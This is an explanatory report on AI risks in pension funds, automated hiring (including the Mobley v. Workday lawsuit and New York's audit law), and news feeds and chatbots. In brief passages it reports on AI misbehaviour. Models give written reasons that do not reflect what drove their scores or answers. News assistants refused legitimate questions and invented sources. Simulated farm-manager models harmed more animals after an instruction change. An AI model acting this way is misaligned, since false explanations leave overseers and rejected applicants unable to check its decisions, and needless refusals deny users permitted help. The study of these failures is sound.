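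The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, concluded in March 2026 that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that present a systemic risk, according to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says that risks are likely to increase, potentially rapidly, as firms expand their use of advanced AI. The committee asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets.

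Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, disagreed, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that the Bank was running simulations focused on herding that could make a sell-off worse. By July, the Bank's strongest warnings about AI were about risks other than herding. AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* quotes it as seeing "a significant increase" in the danger from cyber and operational weaknesses, as well as more stretched share prices.

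According to The Corporate Law Journal, three cloud companies account for 73% of the infrastructure behind financial firms' AI. If one of them went down, many firms could lose their AI tools on the same day. That would be a shared failure, but it would not mean that the firms had made the same investment mistakes.

Pension investors also own many of the same AI companies. At the end of 2025, ten companies made up 21.3% of the Norwegian fund's shares, and seven of those were American technology firms. Tangen told parliament that the fund had never seen such concentration. The fund largely follows an index of the world's share markets, as many pension funds do. A fall in technology shares would therefore hurt them all, even if none had ever used AI to pick shares.

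Of the existing safeguards, trading halts and cash reserves should work much as before, because they do not depend on why funds are selling. They are not always enough, however. Although a five-second pause steadied a futures market in 2010, the gilt market needed a central bank to intervene in 2022.

Trustees spread money among several managers so that one manager's mistake costs them only part of the fund. This protects them less if the managers share a model, because the trustees may then be paying several fees for close to one opinion. In 2022, trustees could have found out that their gilt managers were all borrowing, since that was the strategy the trustees had bought. A shared model is easier to miss, particularly if it is built into a supplier's product, as Varley describes.

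Trustees could roughly estimate ρ by giving all three managers the same hundred past cases to value and comparing their errors. The cases would have to be absent from the model's training data, because otherwise it might have memorised the outcomes. Managers concerned about confidentiality would not have to reveal their methods, since the trustees would need to see only the answers.

On this evidence, general-purpose AI could worsen an old kind of market failure but does not create a new one. It could add a source of correlation that trustees cannot easily see and that may extend across sectors, as when employers share a screening model. How much worse the failure becomes depends on ρ among real funds, which none of these experiments measured.

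## Hiring and whether a rejected applicant can object

When employers share a model and it misjudges a suitable applicant, she can be rejected from every job she applies for. She may never find out about the mistake, because a rejection email rarely gives a reason and the employer may not know the reason. The harm is more concentrated than when pension managers share a model, where millions of savers may each lose a little money from its mistakes.

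### Where an application can disappear

Suppose 400 people apply online for a job in a company's accounts department. Their applications might go through these stages, though few employers automate all of them.

| Stage | What happens | How an applicant can drop out unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Software splits the CV into fields such as job titles and dates | It misreads a two-column layout and records no work experience |
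| Filtering | Fixed rules remove people who lack a requirement | She has an equivalent certificate with a different name |
| Scoring | A program rates how well each CV fits the advertisement | She describes the right experience in unusual words |
| Ranking | A recruiter sees the list in order of score | The recruiter finds enough good people in the top 50 and stops reading |
| Interview | A person or an AI agent asks questions | The AI marks her answers and nobody checks the recording |
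| Decision | A manager chooses from a shortlist | She is not on it |

Ranking is especially hard to object to because nobody decides to reject the applicants who are ranked too low to be read. If a recruiter reads only the top 50 of 400 applications, the other 350 applicants later get an automatic email saying the job has been filled. The program only gave advice, which is the lowest level of delegation, but for those 350 people the result is effectively the same as if it had acted alone.

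The American software company Workday sells tools for several of these stages. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three of the tools. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants for new openings. A past applicant whom Fetch doesn't suggest gets no rejection, because she never applied for the new job.

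According to CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*, numerous surveys have found that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring. These tools could be anything from a chatbot that schedules interviews to a program that ranks every applicant, so the figure is little help in estimating how many CVs go unread by a person.

### Readable rules and unreliable reasons

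A keyword filter might reject a CV that says "paid suppliers' invoices" because it lacks the phrase "accounts payable". *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) reports that 88% of employers surveyed in the United States, Britain and Germany believed their hiring process was rejecting qualified, highly skilled people who did not match the exact criteria. Nearly half of the companies filtered out applicants who had been out of work for more than six months.

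Employers could read those rules and kept using them anyway. But someone who wants to fix a keyword filter can find the faulty rule, change it and work out which past applicants it affected.

A language model would probably recognise that paying suppliers' invoices is accounts payable work. It might give the applicant 62 out of 100 and add that she lacks experience of large organisations. That explanation resembles a keyword filter's rule but, like the AI farm manager's written reasons, it may not be what produced the score. The model calculates the score from the whole CV using billions of numerical parameters, and generates the explanation by a similar calculation.

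In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several language models the same CVs under names that suggested different races and sexes. When they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Yet the models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or sex had played a part. A rejected applicant who obtained it would have read only ordinary remarks about experience and skills.

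Tests outside hiring have found the same problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint about a quarter of the time. Newer models may explain their answers more accurately, but an employer would need to test that before treating a model's explanation as the reason for a rejection.

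People misreport their reasons too. A recruiter who prefers familiar names is unlikely to write that down, and may not realise it. But investigators can retest a model with only the name changed, as with the benefits files, whereas a recruiter would remember the first CV. Karvonen and Marks could also examine the internal calculations of some models, and they cut the gaps to less than 2.5 points by altering the parts associated with race and sex.

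Neither method is much use to an applicant at home. She does not know which model the employer used or what instructions it was given. Testing one CV under two names would tell her little anyway, because a model's score can vary for no apparent reason.

### Whether software discriminates more than employers do

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications with randomly assigned names to 108 of the largest American companies. Employers contacted roughly a quarter of the applicants, but applicants with distinctively Black names heard back 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

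That result is the best available benchmark for human-run hiring, although it is not purely human, because large companies already handled applications with software and the experiment measured only final outcomes. The table compares it with three tests of language models.

| Study | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kline and colleagues (2022) | 108 employers | 2.1 points fewer contacts for Black names |
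| Wilson and Caliskan (2024) | Three models that match CVs to job descriptions | White names favoured in 85% of tests, women's names in 11% |
| An and colleagues (2025) | Five language models scoring about 361,000 CVs | Women scored higher and Black men lower, worth 1 to 3 points in the chance of being hired |
| Karvonen and Marks (2025) | Language models given realistic company details | Black applicants and women favoured, by up to 12 points |

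The models do not even favour the same groups. Wilson and Caliskan's programs compared the text of CVs with that of job descriptions, while the other two studies asked chat models for a judgement. Companies train their chat models to avoid prejudice against minorities, which may have led some of the models to favour minorities instead, though none of these studies proves that.

The sizes of the gaps are also hard to compare, because the first comes from real employers and the rest from laboratory tests. The models are several generations old, but their sensitivity to context is still a problem for any audit. A model that treats names equally in a plain test may stop doing so after an employer pastes in a page about company culture, much as some models on the simulated farm killed more animals after a change to the instructions on steering.

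Swapping names also misses some kinds of unfairness. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether language models prefer CVs they wrote themselves. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. Simple changes aimed at the models' ability to recognise their own writing cut the preference by more than half.

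Human employers respond to polished writing too. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) gave some users of an online job market help with their writing, and employers hired them 8% more often. Clear writing helps with most employers, but an applicant who wants to exploit a model's preference for its own prose has to guess which model will screen her CV. An applicant who wrote her own CV would not know that this had counted against her.

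In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) found evidence in favour of AI at the interview stage. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

Applicants interviewed by the AI got job offers 12% more often, a rise from about 8.7% to 9.7%. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be there after 30 days. When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI. The higher retention suggests that recruiters made better choices rather than just becoming more lenient.

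The AI in this experiment asked the interview questions, and recruiters then judged the record. An employer that used it to reject people before a recruiter saw them could get different results. The jobs were also entry-level, with a fairly standard interview, and software may be better suited to that kind of hiring than to choosing a finance director.

### When every employer makes the same mistake

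Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a suitable applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all rely on one program with the same 30% error rate, they all reject her whenever it makes that mistake, so the chance is 30%.

| How the ten employers screen | Chance that all ten wrongly reject her |
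|---|---|
| Ten unrelated systems | 0.0006% |
| Five systems, two employers each | 0.24% |
| Two systems, five employers each | 9% |
| One shared system | 30% |

In every row, an average of three of the ten employers wrongly reject her. As with the pension funds, you would not see the difference by checking each employer separately. Researchers call this reliance on one system "monoculture", after the farming practice of planting a single crop.

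Human recruiters also make some of the same mistakes as each other. Many distrust career gaps, and the same prejudices turn up at many companies. So the realistic comparison is between human mistakes that partly overlap and software mistakes that may overlap more.

Monoculture can hurt employers as well as applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that two employers can end up with worse staff by sharing a program, even when the program is more accurate than their own recruiters. Here is an example with invented numbers:

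1. Two employers take turns to hire one of three applicants. Each employer's recruiters put the best applicant first about 57% of the time. A program that both could buy does so about 60% of the time.
2. If the employers use their own recruiters and the first one overlooks the best applicant, the second has a fresh chance to notice her.
3. If they share the program, the second employer just takes the next name on the same list.
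4. In a standard statistical model of imperfect rankings, the best applicant ends up with neither job 11.6% of the time when the employers use their own recruiters, and 12.7% when they share the program.

If the best applicant is worth far more than the others, each employer still gains by buying the program, whether or not the other employer buys it. Each pension fund gained from a more accurate shared model in much the same way.

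*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compared how often several systems all failed the same person with how often that would happen by chance. Systems that shared training data failed the same people more often. When systems shared a general-purpose model, the results were mixed and depended heavily on how the researchers had adapted it to each task. An employer's own instructions and data might therefore make its system's mistakes less like those of its rivals' systems.

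Buying from different companies may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

### Mobley v. Workday

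A lawsuit in California depends largely on whether hundreds of employers using one vendor's software amount to one system or many. *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), an order by the judge in the case, sets out the allegations. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later.

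A hundred rejections do not prove that anything was wrong with the software. If an applicant had a 2% chance of getting each job, and the decisions were unrelated, 100 rejections in a row would happen about 13% of the time. The quick rejection suggests a program was involved, but an employer's fixed rule, such as a required certificate, could have produced it without any AI score.

Mobley sued Workday in 2023 rather than the employers. Workday replied that it only supplies software. In July 2024, Judge Lin allowed the main claims to go ahead because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, which would make it their agent. Mobley did not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate, because under the theory of disparate impact it can be enough that a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification.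 Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination.

At the hearing, she asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designed its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers using the tool would not be guilty of intentional discrimination, because they would not know. If the vendor could not count as their agent, it seemed that nobody would be guilty.

In May 2025, the judge provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the complaint plausibly described a uniform policy that applied to all of them. More than 15,000 people have since joined. Workday argued that the age discrimination law did not protect job applicants in this way, but the judge disagreed in March 2026, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately because an appeal would not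 bring the case closer to an end, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

The applicants have had trouble getting records that could settle the matter. In 2025, Mobley asked for data showing which groups the people in Workday's bias tests belonged to. Workday replied that no such data existed, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that answer (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, 2025).

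In a further ruling on 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler let Workday withhold its bias-testing data, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. Attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and the purpose of the tests was to give legal advice. Workday did not lose the privilege by publicly mentioning that it tests for bias.

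She also refused to make Workday hand over data about its customers' applicants, because Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Some of the customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday, and she encouraged the two sides to resolve this. She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays privileged. This is sensible for a company facing a lawsuit, but it also means that a test that found a problem could be kept secret from the people affected.

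On 22 June 2026, the judge mostly rejected Workday's attempt to narrow the case. She let claims under California's anti-discrimination law proceed even for applicants outside the state, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers were liable.

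She also allowed a claim that the software picks up indirect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screens people out because of them. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday was a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

Workday told CNA that the claims are false and that its AI tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". It said the technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously. In June, the judge decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a case. This was not a final ruling on the merits, as the law firm Duane Morris noted on its podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

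In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone Workday's tools had scored, ranked or rejected. According to Duane Morris, they claim in their motion that Black applicants' rejection rates differed from the expected outcome by more than 18 standard deviations, and women's by more than 15. They also claim that many rejections arrived quickly, often at night or at weekends.

A difference of 18 standard deviations rules out chance as an explanation, but the gap may still be small. With a million applicants in each of two groups, rejection rates of 80% and 81% would differ by about 18 standard deviations. The figure also does not show whether the software, the recruiters or differences between the applicants caused the gap.

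Workday responded on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny summarises. In one, Workday asks the judge to refuse the class action, and in the other, to break up the group of more than 15,000. It argues that each employer switches on and configures the tools for itself, and that there is no evidence its AI ever assessed most of the group. It says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the gaps and could not analyse age because the data did not include it. It also says applicants described the same rejections and silence whether they applied to the 112 employers that had turned on one of the disputed tools or the nearly 500 that had not.

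The comparison of employers would be useful evidence if it used rejection rates for similar jobs and applicants. Nobody can calculate those rates from a list of bad experiences, because the people who join a lawsuit over hiring are almost all applicants who were rejected.

Workday also argues that a class action could not produce common answers for all these people, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*. If employers' settings make the tools behave very differently, the legal case for a single lawsuit is weaker, and so is the monoculture risk of a shared mistake.

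If Workday wins on the age group, the group's members could still sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Few people would pay for a lawyer and a statistician over a job they might not have got anyway. The judge has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027. No court has ruled on whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

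A rejected applicant who sues may not find out whether the employer used AI either. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions which show that an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without the court deciding that question.

### What New York City's audits have revealed

New York City tried to make bias testing public. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool in advance. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group:

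impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. The law also does not require auditors to look at age or disability, so the audits would not address two of the main claims against Workday. The ratio cannot show whether a tool wrongly rejected a particular person.

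Few employers have published anything. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, which the city's rules define narrowly. An employer that decides its recruiters give more weight to other factors than to the tool's output can conclude that it has nothing to publish, and outsiders cannot easily check this.

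The city has not checked very effectively either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance. The auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

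According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants therefore often did not know that AI had screened them, so they had no reason to complain. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

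So far, the law has produced more evidence about employers' disclosure than about bias in their software. Its weaknesses are the same for any kind of software, because an employer can keep quiet about a keyword filter as easily as about a language model. Better enforcement would produce more ratios, but to object, an applicant would still need to know that a program had scored her and have someone at the company who could reconsider the decision.

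Employers could find some of their mistakes without understanding the software. In the example of 400 applicants, a recruiter could read 20 CVs chosen at random from the 350 that nobody opened. If a tenth of those 350 people were suitable, the sample would have an almost 90% chance of including at least one. If ten employers with similar numbers of applicants all did this, someone who applied to all ten and whom their shared program always ranked too low would have about a 44% chance of having her CV read by at least one recruiter.

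## News selection and what the public gets to know

People who miss a news story usually don't know they missed it, whereas a rejected job applicant knows she didn't get the job. Many people now let software choose their news stories. The latest *Digital News Report* from Oxford University's Reuters Institute (2026) is based on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. About 54% got news from social media and video networks, compared with 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

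Two kinds of software select news. A ranking program orders existing posts for each reader. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT finds sources, chooses among them and writes a new text. Either can make an accurate report hard to find, but only an assistant can also misquote it.

### How a feed picks its top story

For each post a reader might see, a ranking program predicts how likely she is to like it, repost it, reply to it and so on. It then adds up the predictions:

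score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted chance that the reader takes it)

Twitter puts the posts with the highest scores at the top of the feed. It published much of its code in March 2023, and Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls the algorithm a standard program of the kind most major platforms use. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a revised set of weights, in which a like counts 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5.

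The table applies those three weights to three invented posts and gives the chances as percentages. The last column shows the scores if the company cuts the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 1 and changes nothing else.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A politician insults a rival | 4% | 2% | 3% | **44.5** | 7 |
| A report on a hospital closure | 6% | 5% | 1% | 21.5 | 9 |
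| A video of a rescued dog | 20% | 4% | 0.5% | 20.75 | **14.5** |

Lowering only the weight for replies moves the insult from first place to last and puts the dog post first. The hospital report would rank first if the company also raised the weight of a repost to 10. The formula doesn't measure whether a post is true or whether voters need to know about it, so the score is a proxy objective, like crop yield.

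X, formerly Twitter, uses a longer list of actions. Heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* describes a model that also predicts whether a reader will linger on a post, follow its author, or block, mute or report the account. X built the model from Grok, a general-purpose language model, but X's version only ranks posts, so it is still narrow automation. Outsiders can read the formula but cannot work out why a given post reached a given reader. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that the company has not released the training data or the final model.

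Platform staff don't approve the order of each person's feed, but they can change everyone's feed at once. In 2021 Facebook made political and civic news less visible, as *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) notes. According to Press Gazette, Facebook made publishers' posts more prominent again last year, and use of the platform for news has started to grow.

### Experiments on ranked feeds

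During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let academics experiment on both platforms. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some volunteers to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left others on the ranked one. The experiment ran for three months with more than 20,000 people on each platform.

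People with the chronological feed spent less time on the platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook they saw over two-thirds more material from untrustworthy sources, but about half as much uncivil material. The experiment found no significant effect on how polarised people were, what they knew about the news or whether they voted.

The ranked feed in this comparison differed from Facebook's usual one because Meta made 63 emergency changes during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. The original paper did not report these changes. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a separate set of Meta's data that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period.

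Guess and colleagues found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% fall, the ordinary ranked feed would have had only about 22% less than the chronological feed (1 − 0.59/0.76). This estimate is rough at best, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and their study periods only partly overlap. The changes might also have hidden an effect on polarisation by making the ranked feed calmer than usual, but nobody has shown that they did.

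Holden Thorp, editor-in-chief of *Science*, which published the paper, said the paper did not need a correction but its readers should know about the concerns, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta had no power to censor the results. Still, Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

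Later researchers managed without a platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, recruited 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024. Each installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and rearranged it before the user saw it. The experiment worked as follows:

1. For three days, everybody's feed stayed as it was.
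2. A language model then scored each political post on eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for partisan violence. It flagged posts with at least four.
3. For the next seven days, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra ones into other people's. Two control groups kept their normal feeds.
4. Afterwards, people rated how warmly they felt towards the other party's supporters, from 0 to 100 degrees.

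People who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of change in American attitudes. But the margins of error extend almost to zero, and the final survey came a day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have faded soon after.

Most participants did not notice any change in their feeds, and the number of visits, likes and reposts did not differ significantly. A platform could perhaps make its feed less hostile without losing much business. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a larger test of five alternative ranking programs, claims in its subtitle to have reduced polarisation without sacrificing engagement. This is a point in favour of capable AI, because a formula that only counts likes and replies cannot take the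 meaning of posts into account.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's own ranked feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so the researchers could see what happened when people turned ranking on as well as off.

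Turning on algorithmic ranking made people's opinions more conservative. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, the share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable was 5.5 percentage points higher, and the share who viewed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively was 7.4 points lower. Turning ranking off had no comparable effect.

### Why the results differ

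The experiments changed different things and measured different attitudes.

| Change to the feed | Hostility to the other party | Opinions on issues |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking turned off (Facebook and Instagram, 2020) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Ranking turned off (X, 2023) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Ranking turned on (X, 2023) | No clear effect | More conservative |
| Fewer hostile posts (X, 2024) | Slightly lower | Not tested |
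| More hostile posts (X, 2024) | Slightly higher | Not tested |

Gauthier and colleagues think the effects of ranking persist after it is turned off. On X, ranking showed people more conservative activists, and some people began to follow them. Those who later switch to a chronological feed still follow the same accounts, so they keep seeing much the same opinions. Most of the volunteers in 2020 had presumably used a ranked feed for years, so turning it off for three months may have come too late to undo its effect on which accounts they followed.

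This explanation fits the pattern, but the result for turning ranking on comes from 1,206 people who had all deliberately chosen the chronological feed over X's default. Such people may react differently to a ranked feed than other users. The effect also came mainly from Republicans and independents.

Piccardi and colleagues removed about nine-tenths of the most hostile posts. Swapping one feed for another changes the whole mix of posts, including football posts and jokes, and leaves many hostile posts in both feeds.

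These experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same, so they cannot show what happens when a politician learns that insults score highly and starts writing more of them.

### Assistants that rewrite the news

About 10% of people worldwide now use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, but only 1% call them their main source, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Press Gazette reports that use is not rising in Britain or the United States.

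Among those users, 42% ask follow-up questions about a story, and 35% ask for the latest news. A third ask the chatbot how reliable a news source is, a judgement people used to leave to editors or make themselves.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested the assistants with the BBC. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists then assessed the answers. The main results, as the EBU (2025) and AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* give them, were these:

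| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| At least one significant issue of any kind | 45% |
| Serious sourcing problem, such as a missing or wrong attribution | 31% |
| Major accuracy problem, such as an invented or outdated detail | 20% |
| At least one significant issue, Gemini only | 76% |

The 45% would include accurate answers with misleading attributions, so it is not a rate of false answers. Gemini also raises it substantially. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

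A companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists the kinds of error. Assistants invented links or credited a story to an outlet that had only reprinted it. They also refused to answer legitimate questions, gave answers that were swayed by a question's wording, and sounded too confident. A confident tone gives readers less reason to check the links.

The journalists worked for broadcasters that have an interest in how assistants use their reporting. They did not grade newspaper articles in the same way, so the figures do not show how much worse assistants are than the press. Assistants had improved since an earlier BBC test and have changed again since 2025, so current ones may well do better than those tested.

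In December 2024, Apple's iPhone software condensed several BBC alerts into a summary with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name, though the BBC had not reported this. Another summary named the winner of the world darts championship before the final had begun. In January 2025, after complaints from the BBC and others, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

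Human editors also write bad headlines, but the BBC's editors could not see these before they appeared, because the software wrote them on each reader's phone from whatever alerts were waiting there. The BBC had no list of the false summaries and no way to tell who had read them, and it could complain only because somebody noticed.

### Whether news is a special case

If a pension fund or an employer misuses AI, the people harmed can tell a journalist, and voters can demand a fix. If AI also distorts the news, they may lose that remedy. On this view, news selection matters more than the other three sectors because it affects the public's ability to oversee them. In The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, Jean Philip De Tender of the EBU similarly argues that people who do not know what to trust end up trusting nothing, which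 can deter them from taking part in democracy.

The Post Office scandal gives this view some support. The magazine *Computer Weekly* reported subpostmasters' complaints about Horizon in 2009. The government announced a law to quash the convictions in January 2024, days after millions of people had watched a television drama about the case. The facts had been public for years, but ministers now knew that a great many voters had learned them in the same week.

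But news was only one way to hold the Post Office to account. Court cases established that Horizon was unreliable and ended Robodebt's averaging. A pensions regulator can inspect a fund without press coverage, although public anger may determine whether it gets the money and powers to do so.

There is also little direct evidence that ranking weakens public oversight. The most relevant finding is that X's ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological one, and 27% more from political activists. Somebody who relied on the ranked feed would be less likely to see a newspaper's report on a hiring lawsuit. But Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in what people knew about the news, and researchers did not test in any of these experiments whether people could recognise wrongdoing by an institution.

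The claim is right about how the sectors depend on one another, but it does not show that AI has already damaged public oversight or that the danger is new. Newspapers have always had editors who left stories out and owners with opinions. Lord Beaverbrook, who owned the *Daily Express*, told a British royal commission in 1948 that he ran the paper purely to make propaganda.

This is a strong reply for ranked feeds. Somebody still chooses the ranking weights, just as somebody chose the front page, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the platform owner's preferences. Kasy's question about who sets the objective applies to both Beaverbrook and Elon Musk. But the owner's preferences don't explain everything. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, years before Musk bought the company.

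### What a tailored answer takes away

Anyone who distrusted the *Daily Express* could buy a copy and read what its readers had read. Rivals could mock it, a person it had libelled could use the page as evidence in court, and libraries kept it. A ranked feed weakens this common record because each reader sees a different selection, but others can usually still find the posts. An assistant's text is itself private, and somebody who asks the same question an hour later may get different words and sources.

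Suppose 10,000 savers ask an assistant whether their pension fund is in trouble. If a fifth of the answers contain a major accuracy problem, as in the EBU's test, 2,000 people are misinformed. Some may think the fund has frozen withdrawals and others that the government guarantees it. The fund cannot reply to claims it has never seen, and a newspaper that publishes the correct figures may not reach the people who need them. Those who do see the article may not realise it contradicts what they were told.

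If scattered mistakes are unrelated, they partly cancel out across the public, as unrelated errors do across pension funds, and they are less likely than shared mistakes to cause a run on a fund or swing an election. A false front page pushes all its readers the same way, but it is easy to spot, and one printed correction deals with it. If an assistant leans consistently in one direction, many readers share the same error but can't easily compare what they were told, which makes it harder to spot than a false front page.

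The common record was never complete, because people have always picked up some news in conversations that nobody wrote down, and many read only papers they agreed with. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* warns that tailored answers could splinter public debate, but also says that chatbots can make complicated subjects easier to follow and introduce people to a wider range of views. For example, a saver who gives up on her fund's annual report might understand an assistant's explanation of it.

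The original articles also still exist, and some users check them. The Decoder reports that 4% regularly click through, but the Reuters Institute calculated that figure from all its respondents, including people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, so perhaps four in nine of those users click through regularly, if they remember their habits correctly. Chatbot users are also more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click to verify something. They can check original reporting only while somebody pays for it, and publishers fear that readers who are satisfied with an assistant's answer will stop visiting their sites.

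Of the problems in this sector, mistakes in chatbot answers that only one user sees are the most likely to be new in kind. A program that only orders posts does not write answers, and the usual safeguard, a public correction, depends on other people being able to see the mistake. The problem is still small because 1% of people rely mainly on chatbots for news.

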